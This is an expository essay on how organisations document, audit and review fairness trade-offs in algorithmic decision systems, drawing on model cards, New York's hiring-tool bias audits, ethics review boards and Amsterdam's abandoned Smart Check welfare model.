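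As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply, though a lender may keep an Annex IV file as preparation. Annex III of the Act classes creditworthiness assessments of people as high-risk, and the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks Brussels has only gained time.

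### What developers write down

Most voluntary documentation leaves out what a reader would need to judge a fairness trade-off. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of its 74,970 models (43%) had model cards. Those models attracted 90.5% of downloads, so most users could at least find a card.

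The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% one on evaluation. Only 27% of the evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4% of all the cards. Even those results tended to be averages over the whole test set, which can hide errors concentrated in one group. Cards were also becoming less likely over time to have sections on limitations or evaluation.

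Lack of time is probably not the main reason. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. The new cards made no clear difference to the first batch of 26 models, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. If the increase is real, developers have a reason to write cards, but not necessarily candid ones, since a card that reported unequal error rates might put users off.

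Templates can fill a section without anyone thinking about it. Software had apparently generated the environmental impact section in 85% of the 639 cards that had one. Automation was useful for reporting emissions, but Gebru and colleagues wanted to avoid it in datasheets.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyses 100 Hugging Face cards and finds evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, but information on interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings) in only about 20%. The 90% figure is far above the 15% that Liang and colleagues found, but much of the difference probably comes from which models were chosen and how the cards were scored, so it is weak evidence of progress. *TEDI* (2025) applies 143 questions to the documentation of more than 100 multimodal datasets (those combining material such as images and text) and concludes that many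 datasets common in research fall short of minimum ethical standards.

Practice inside companies is harder to observe. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports on interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who also answered questions from the datasheet template. The study found that existing approaches to documentation were largely "ad hoc and myopic".

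### Whether datasheets change what engineers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran an experiment on this, also published as a paper in 2021. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces in its shops and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All received a sample of 171 photos, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd randomly selected 11 engineers to also receive a datasheet. The engineers then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do.

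Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and they relied on it heavily to understand the problems they found. Boyd had planted four problems: biased recognition, the privacy of the people in the photos, the privacy of shoppers, and the punishment of people for crimes they had not committed. Her datasheet stated that the photos over-represented white men and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. Part of the effect may therefore be that engineers notice a problem when they are told about it. That helps, but only if whoever writes the datasheet already knows about the problem and is willing to admit it.

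The sample was small, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when the participants may have been unusually alert to racial bias. The engineers also did not have to choose between fairness metrics. An engineer who notices that a system makes more mistakes about one group still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce those mistakes.

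### What a good record makes possible

Better records are worth the effort only if people can use them, for example to contest a decision. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes how the UK government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel the 2020 exams. Nearly 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, and how they had shaped the design. According to Pamuk, this explanation allowed the public to connect particular choices with the people they harmed. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The algorithm had broken no law on due process or discrimination, so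 a check for legal compliance would not have revealed the problem.

A record can also help an organisation be consistent. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose that an agency assign a weight to each kind of error, minimise the weighted total, and keep the gap between groups' false negative rates within a small margin. The agency then has to state how much worse one error is than the other, and they argue that being able to justify that ratio earns public trust.

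The lender's accounts imply such a ratio, since a missed defaulter costs it ten times as much as a wrongful refusal. Wu and colleagues suggest that for credit cards a missed defaulter should count less than a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal, because refusing credit to poor households who deserve it does more social harm. Writing down both ratios shows that they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because the lender has counted only its own losses. Recording such ratios would also expose any inconsistency between the lender's mortgages and its car loans.

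Records also help people learn from experience. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier that detects toxic comments. The first performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version treated these sentences more equally. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers who wrote a card for every release might catch such problems sooner. The lender could likewise record its forecast of what Rule 2 would cost and check it a year later.

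Finally, a record can give people something definite to argue about. *Value Cards* (2020) presents a teaching exercise in which students receive cards for eight versions of a model. The cards list each version's accuracy, false positive and false negative rates, and gaps between groups. Students can see what they would give up by choosing one version over another, and they discuss whether the choice is worth it.

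### Does reporting every metric leave the choice open?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, object that readers cannot tell from a full set of numbers which one matters. A lender can publish approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for every group, and its readers will still have to decide which differences are acceptable. The choice also has consequences that the metrics don't show. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which equal approval rates harmed a disadvantaged group, because many of its members received loans they could not afford and defaulted. Equalising false positive rates did not have this effect. They conclude that choosing a metric requires conceptual work on what fairness is for, and offer a method for doing it.

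Defenders of model cards can accept most of this. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to say which error rates they prioritised and why, so a complete card records a choice as well as a list of metrics. But developers still have to make that choice, and they can complete the card with a bad reason. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the selection of metrics with greenwashing, in which companies publicise favourable environmental figures and omit the rest. Requiring developers to list every metric prevents this. For example, a lender that has to report all its error rates cannot advertise equal precision and omit its false positive rates.

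This protection is limited because, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubt that cards will soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also recommend third-party audits.

### Who can use the record?

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model affects. Pamuk raises a similar worry, arguing that technical disclosure gives the public too much information, because few people can interpret a model's parameters, and too little, because the details mean nothing without further explanation. The public therefore needs experts to select and explain the material. Those experts often work for the companies that build the systems, have interests of their own and answer to nobody for how they use this influence. A policy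 meant to make officials accountable thus creates a second group whom the public cannot hold to account.

Pamuk's best example is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and methods, commissioning outside evaluations and letting a researcher observe the staff. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting its recommendations. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. Pamuk objects that this stayed a dispute among experts, and that officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

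Pamuk's remedy is what she calls a system-level justification, in which officials explain in ordinary language why they set up the system, why it optimises one thing and not another, and who gains and loses, using standards that citizens can debate. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, so that it could revoke their visas. Pamuk thinks a list of the phrases the model weighted most heavily would raise more questions than it answered. She would ask, among other things, how the department weighed wrongly revoking a visa against overlooking a terrorist sympathiser.

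That question is about a trade-off between errors, so her argument supports documenting such trade-offs. Her criticism applies most strongly to disclosures about a model's inner workings. The lender can explain its choice without them, by telling applicants how many more reliable people Rule 2 would accept, how many more borrowers would default and what that would cost. Most applicants could follow that and form an opinion.

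They would still need experts to check the figures, but dependence on experts is less worrying when the experts are independent and can contradict one another. ProPublica's journalists were intermediaries too, and they challenged the developer of COMPAS. Pamuk wants other ways of holding experts to account alongside transparency. The disagreement in Allegheny County about how the tool affected racial disparities is partly factual, so a public justification would not have resolved it.

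In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often act on reasons that people without their training cannot fully understand. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent acceptable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, or restrict themselves to decisions they can easily justify. In the second case, the demand for reasons has changed the decision, possibly for the worse. An experienced loan officer might know that seasonal workers in group A often miss a payment in winter and catch up in spring, but have no figures to prove it. If every exception needs a reason that outsiders will accept, she may stop making exceptions. The same pressure could lead a lender to pick the metric that is easiest to explain over the one its staff think fairest.

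Nguyen weighs the loss of expertise against the benefit of transparency, which also exposes corruption and bias, so he does not conclude that experts should work in secret. One way to reduce the loss is to write different records for different readers. The loan officer could explain her exceptions to a supervisor who knows the trade, while the lender publishes its error rates and its reasons for choosing the rule.

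The objection is also weaker for the choice between metrics than for individual cases. Statisticians know better than the public what Rule 2 would do, but they have no special authority on whether a reliable applicant's chance of a loan is worth €9,000. Some relevant knowledge does come from experience. A social worker who knows what an unjustified investigation does to a family may find it hard to explain to an outsider's satisfaction. A record that leaves this out will make the investigation look less harmful than it is.

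## Audits and review boards: checking a choice and making one

A lender that publishes its error rates may have miscalculated them or may be lying. An audit independently checks such claims. It needs a criterion to check against, evidence, an auditor with no stake in the result, and some consequence if the system fails.

The lender has to choose between Rule 1 (equal shares of correct flags) and Rule 2 (equal false positive rates). Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so an auditor would need the lender to grant loans to a random sample of flagged applicants and wait. Suppose the sample confirms the lender's figures. If the criterion is predictive parity, Rule 1 passes and Rule 2 fails, because 71% of Rule 2's flags are correct in A and 62.5% in B. If the criterion is equal false positive rates, the results are reversed. Both audits would be accurate, because an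 audit can establish that the lender conforms to a metric, but someone has to choose the metric first.

In-house auditors usually take their criterion from the company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for employees who audit their own firm's systems before launch. The auditors compare the intended use with the firm's declared principles, map the people involved, collect documents such as model cards and datasheets, test the system, and then weigh the results against the principles and plan how to reduce the risks. They can examine data and design decisions that outsiders rarely see, while the product can still change. But they lose some independence because, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. And a company principle against unfair bias does not specify whether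 the lender's auditors should test for equal precision or equal false positive rates.

Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe a more open-ended audit, which they do not expect to codify ethics. Auditors compare an organisation's conduct with ethical principles or norms to bring out the values a system already embodies and get people to discuss them. An auditor might point out to the lender that Rule 1 puts the reliability of a flag above equal risks for reliable applicants, and ask whether the managers intended that. This goes further than counting errors, but the managers still have to answer the question. When Mökander and Floridi followed such an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year, the main difficulties were ordinary management problems, such as agreeing on the audit's scope and getting a decentralised firm to adopt common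 standards.

### New York's rule for hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

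The law's implementing rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), requires the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 40 advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

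This is demographic parity written as a ratio, and the auditor can compute it without knowing who could do the job. Suppose 50 of the men and 30 of the women could do it, and compare two tools.

| | Tool 1, men | Tool 1, women | Tool 2, men | Tool 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 35 of 50 | 27 of 30 |
| Other applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 6 of 70 | 5 of 50 | 13 of 70 |
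| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of selections that are correct | 80% | 80% | 88% | 68% |

Tool 1 gets a poor ratio, even though an able woman has the same chance as an able man. Tool 2 gets a perfect ratio, even though able men have a worse chance than able women. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains the difference in ability, or who distrusts how employers measure ability, may well prefer Tool 2. But an able man whom Tool 2 rejects also has a reasonable complaint. The auditor takes no part in that disagreement, because the city decided which number to publish. Auditors may add other metrics, but the rule doesn't require it.

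New York City took this metric from federal guidelines on hiring tests. In the notice adopting the rule, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes the calculations as consistent with Section 1607.4 of those guidelines (DCWP, 2023). That section contains the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The city adopted the ratio without the 80% threshold. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a disparity found in an audit, though they remain subject to general laws against discrimination.

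A pass mark of four-fifths would not have helped the lender choose between the rules, because both clear it. Under Rule 1, the lender approves 76% of applicants in A and 88% in B, an impact ratio of 0.86. Under Rule 2, it approves 86% and 88%, a ratio of 0.98. If the auditor counted refusals instead, Rule 1 would look much worse, because it refuses 24% of applicants in A and 12% in B, a ratio of 0.5.

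For tools that score candidates, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers hire the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% and 4%. The ratio is then 0.25, but the published audit would still report 1. Gerchick and colleagues note that employers set very different cut-offs for the same tool, so the prescribed metric often fails to describe what happens to applicants.

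A defender of procedure can correctly reply that the metric came out of one. An elected council passed the law, and DCWP held two rounds of public comment before it adopted the rule. The judgement took place during that procedure, and even an auditor who applies the rule perfectly inherits the decisions made there. Interested parties could influence those decisions. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

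### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.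 Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because the fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth much more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began to search, and did not explain why.

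Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it appears to, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group, so even this simple metric needed interpretation.

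Missing data made the ratios even less certain, because 83% of the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In the earlier example, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If another 50 applicants were of unknown sex and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of unknowns, and found that in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

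### Audit-washing and enforcement

Critics call it "audit-washing" when an audit makes a system look fair without properly testing it. New York's audits include some plain examples. At least one auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such a test would produce reassuring ratios for any tool. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a fail.

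As a safeguard, the rule requires auditors to be independent, which disqualifies anyone who helped to develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer still selects the auditor, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rule largely leaves it to the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants repeat business could favour the employer at each of these steps. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for Eticas, a firm that built software to help employers comply, also see problems. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists the law's metrics and the reliability of the data among the matters that other cities should handle better.

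Enforcement might have corrected some of this, but there was little of it for two years. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

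DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, and the city has since given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department newly eager to pursue complex, data-driven investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should lead to more and better audits, but an employer could still publish a ratio of 0.6, keep the tool and risk a discrimination suit.

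### Boards that make the judgement

An auditor with a fixed criterion checks whether a system meets it, while members of a review board can also discuss what the criterion should be.

Stanford University has such a board for research, called the Ethics and Society Review. It considers risks to people outside a study, whereas university ethics committees traditionally consider only risks to participants. Researchers who apply for certain grants write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and can ask for changes, and the researchers receive no money until they have completed the process.

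In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of the review they ran with a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, harmful secondary uses, and who was represented in the data. The survey results are self-reported, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. Still, if even a third of the teams changed their plans, the review influenced projects at the design stage, which an audit of the finished systems could not have done.

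Organisations bring ethical questions about particular algorithms to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. For each one, it convenes a commission of experts and stakeholders, who deliberate and issue written advice. It publishes the problem and the advice together in a growing collection it calls "algoprudence", after jurisprudence, and hopes that others with similar problems will use it.

An early case concerned an online retailer that let customers pay after delivery and used an algorithm to predict who would default. Customers with a prepaid SIM card defaulted more often than those with a phone subscription, and the company asked whether it could use card type as an input. In *Type of SIM card as a predictor variable to detect payment fraud* (2022), the commission advised against it. Its members thought card type was probably a proxy for characteristics such as ethnicity or income, so the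 model risked excluding vulnerable groups from the service. There were no national data on how closely card type and demographic group were related, and without such data they did not think the company could justify using the variable.

An auditor who lacked the same data could only have reported that the test was impossible. The commission also decided who should bear the consequences of the missing data, and chose the company. This is a contestable normative judgement. A retailer might reply that customers who pay on time also face higher prices when it cannot predict defaults. But the commission gave its reasons, so the retailer can dispute them, and another company can ask whether its own case is relevantly different, for instance because it has the data.

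In a later case from 2023, a commission considered which characteristics a municipality could use to select welfare recipients for re-examination. It accepted risk profiling under strict conditions and held that the choice of characteristics should depend on the purpose of the re-examination. A city that wants to find people who need help may use a wider range than one that wants to detect undue payments. This resembles the Fairness Compass's distinction between predictions that help people and predictions that harm them, but here people debated the question for one actual system instead of following a decision tree.

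Algoprudence has two gaps as a way of settling trade-offs between metrics. First, both cases were about which inputs a model may use, and removing an input does not equalise error rates. The lender could drop every suspect variable and still face the choice between Rule 1 and Rule 2, because the base rates would still differ. Second, Algorithm Audit borrows the idea of precedent from the courts but has no equivalent of a higher court, so if two commissions reached opposite conclusions on similar facts, a company could follow whichever it liked.

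### Power, membership and timing

An organisation can also ignore a board. In 2022, a majority of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of drones armed with the weapon. Shortly afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop attacks in schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The board's vote had no formal force, so Axon presumably paused because of the publicity. Bovens would count that as an informal consequence, but board members can resign only once. Stanford's panel is better placed because researchers' funding depends on its review. Algorithm Audit can rely only on the quality of its arguments and any embarrassment a company feels at rejecting them in public.

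The more power a board has, the more its membership matters. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI and dissolved it little more than a week later, after thousands of employees objected to the views of one of its members. A panel of bankers and a panel of debt counsellors might each deliberate carefully about the lender's two rules and choose differently, so whoever appoints the panel has a large say in the result. Mixing the two groups would help, but somebody would still have to decide the proportions.

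Auditors can end up making a review board's choices without having been appointed to do so. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest online platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to, for example, fundamental rights and the democratic process. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) review the audit duties in this act and in the UK's Online Safety Act. They observe that the legislation requires platforms to assess their algorithms but does not specify methods. They expect traditional audit firms to play a large part in filling that gap, with standardised procedures and tight timelines that could weaken the laws' broader aims. New York avoided this problem by fixing the metric in advance, but that metric often fails to measure what matters. Where legislators leave the criterion open, the people who write the audit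 manuals make the value judgement, and few citizens will know who they are.

Most audits also begin after the employer has chosen an objective and paid for the tool. One of the examples in New York's own rule is an employer that uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". The auditor computes how often each group scores above the median. If the impact ratio is 1, the employer has a clean audit, even though nobody has asked whether it is fair to score people on culture fit. Internal auditors who follow Raji and colleagues start earlier, and Stanford's panel starts before a system exists. Algorithm Audit's commissions vary in timing, and the retailer asked about one variable, not whether to offer credit for online shopping at all.

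### Can ordinary people do this?

If boards need members who are neither experts nor insiders, it matters whether such people can reason about algorithms. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people recruited online to act as auditors. Each person assessed up to three of 13 imaginary government systems, for tasks ranging from allocating public housing to optimising renewable energy. For each system, they rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups it might harm and chose which group developers should protect first.

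Participants gave higher ratings to uses with higher stakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, detecting immigration fraud averaged 4.33 and optimising renewable energy averaged 3.20. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers considered vulnerable, but on average they named only about half of these groups. About 87% agreed that algorithms should sometimes take people's backgrounds into account to reach fairer decisions, and 74% rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data.

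Jackson and colleagues conclude that participants reason from values when they weigh fairness trade-offs, and adapt those values to each case. They call this "principled subjectivity". Their evidence is mixed. About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between people, but that could just mean that some people are more cautious than others. Participants' scores on a standard questionnaire about personal values did not predict their ratings. 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but about half also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider people's needs and well-being. Before starting, everyone had seen a worked example by a fictional social worker who cared about disadvantaged groups, which may have suggested what a good answer looked like.

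The study is also relevant to who should sit on a board. Gender, age, income, education and minority status made no significant difference to the risk ratings, and Jackson and colleagues infer that public participation should focus more on good deliberation than on demographic representation. But the study had only 110 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Participants also had no personal stake in the systems. A welfare recipient and a taxpayer may agree that a mistake would be serious but disagree about which mistake is worse.

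The researchers also did not present any fairness metrics to the participants. The participants gave up nothing by choosing which group to protect first, whereas a board that prefers Rule 2 has to accept 50 more defaults.

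## Amsterdam's welfare check: a test of the full set of procedures

Amsterdam applied nearly all of these procedures to Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that it began developing in 2019. The city put the model through bias tests, impact assessments and expert reviews, and consulted welfare recipients. It abandoned the model in November 2023, after a pilot on real applicants.

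When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at the door, and the money may arrive late. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

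The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

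The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

### The Participation Council objects

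The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed Smart Check. The city had first presented the system to the council in late 2021. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account for the city research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections from the council's advice of March 2022. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and similar variables as signs of fraud, and disproportionate to process personal data in this way to find a small percentage of irregularities. It also objected that the city was using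 algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Its members wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

The council based its second objection on an estimate that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This roughly fits the city's own figures. If caseworkers flag about 7% of people and investigators find nothing in more than half of those cases, about 3% remain. For every 1,000 applicants, the model would therefore score about 970 who had done nothing wrong to help find the other 30. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, but the council objected to the scoring itself, and no fairness metric measures whether scoring people is proportionate.

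The developers removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the members had distrusted the system from the start. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but the members had reason to fear one. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

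### One model, two directions of bias

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model for bias. Experts re-examined recent applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

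The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run further tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes these results for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group with a flag | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
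| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (100% minus the PPV), because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. A city that followed the Fairness Compass's advice to equalise precision (the PPV) would have concluded that Dutch applicants needed protection.

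The size of the bias also depends on the metric. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants when everyone in each group is counted, and 1.7 times as often when only those with nothing to investigate are counted. The first ratio compares false positive shares and the second compares false positive rates. The 30% from the city's test matches the first, but Lighthouse Reports, which defines the two terms separately, sometimes calls the share a "rate". Reading the 30% as the extra risk for an innocent non-Dutch applicant would underestimate that extra risk by more than half.

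### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted all groups to share that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought using this metric would mean focusing narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglecting the overall impact on vulnerable groups.

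*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, points out that the false positive share also has a practical advantage. An office can calculate it from the number of wrong flags and the size of each group. To calculate the false positive rate, the office would also need to know how many people without a flag had nothing to investigate, and investigators rarely look at those people.

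The handbook reproduces a decision tree from the University of Chicago. For systems that can hurt the people they select, the last question is which group the user is most concerned about, and the answer determines the metric. It is the false positive share for "everyone without regard for actual outcome", the false discovery rate for people who are under investigation, and the false positive rate for people who should not be under investigation. The tree gives no reason to prefer one of these answers, and the handbook advises developers to discuss the choice with stakeholders, including a representative sample of the people affected.

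An earlier question in the tree is whether the user trusts the labels, meaning the judgements in the data about who needed investigation. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Answering "no" would have led the user to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the decision would change if, for example, the applicant's nationality were different.

### What equal shares mean for innocent applicants

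In any group, the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. The published figures therefore reveal that last quantity:

- Non-Dutch: 17.68/43.88, or about 40%
- Dutch: 13.70/25.86, or about 53%

If the city had equalised the false positive shares at 15%, the false positive rates would still have differed. 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so the rates would have been about 37% and 28%. The model would have passed the city's test but flagged non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants in the same position. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rates at 30%, the false positive shares would have been 12% for non-Dutch applicants and 16% for Dutch applicants, and Dutch applicants would have carried more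 of the burden as the city defined it.

Equal shares give a randomly chosen member of each group the same chance of a wrongful investigation. But an innocent non-Dutch applicant can object that she faces a higher risk than an innocent Dutch applicant only because a larger share of the other non-Dutch applicants had something to investigate. The city's stated aim was to spread the burden evenly, but this does not settle whether to spread it over everyone in a group or only over the innocent, who are the only people who can be wrongfully investigated.

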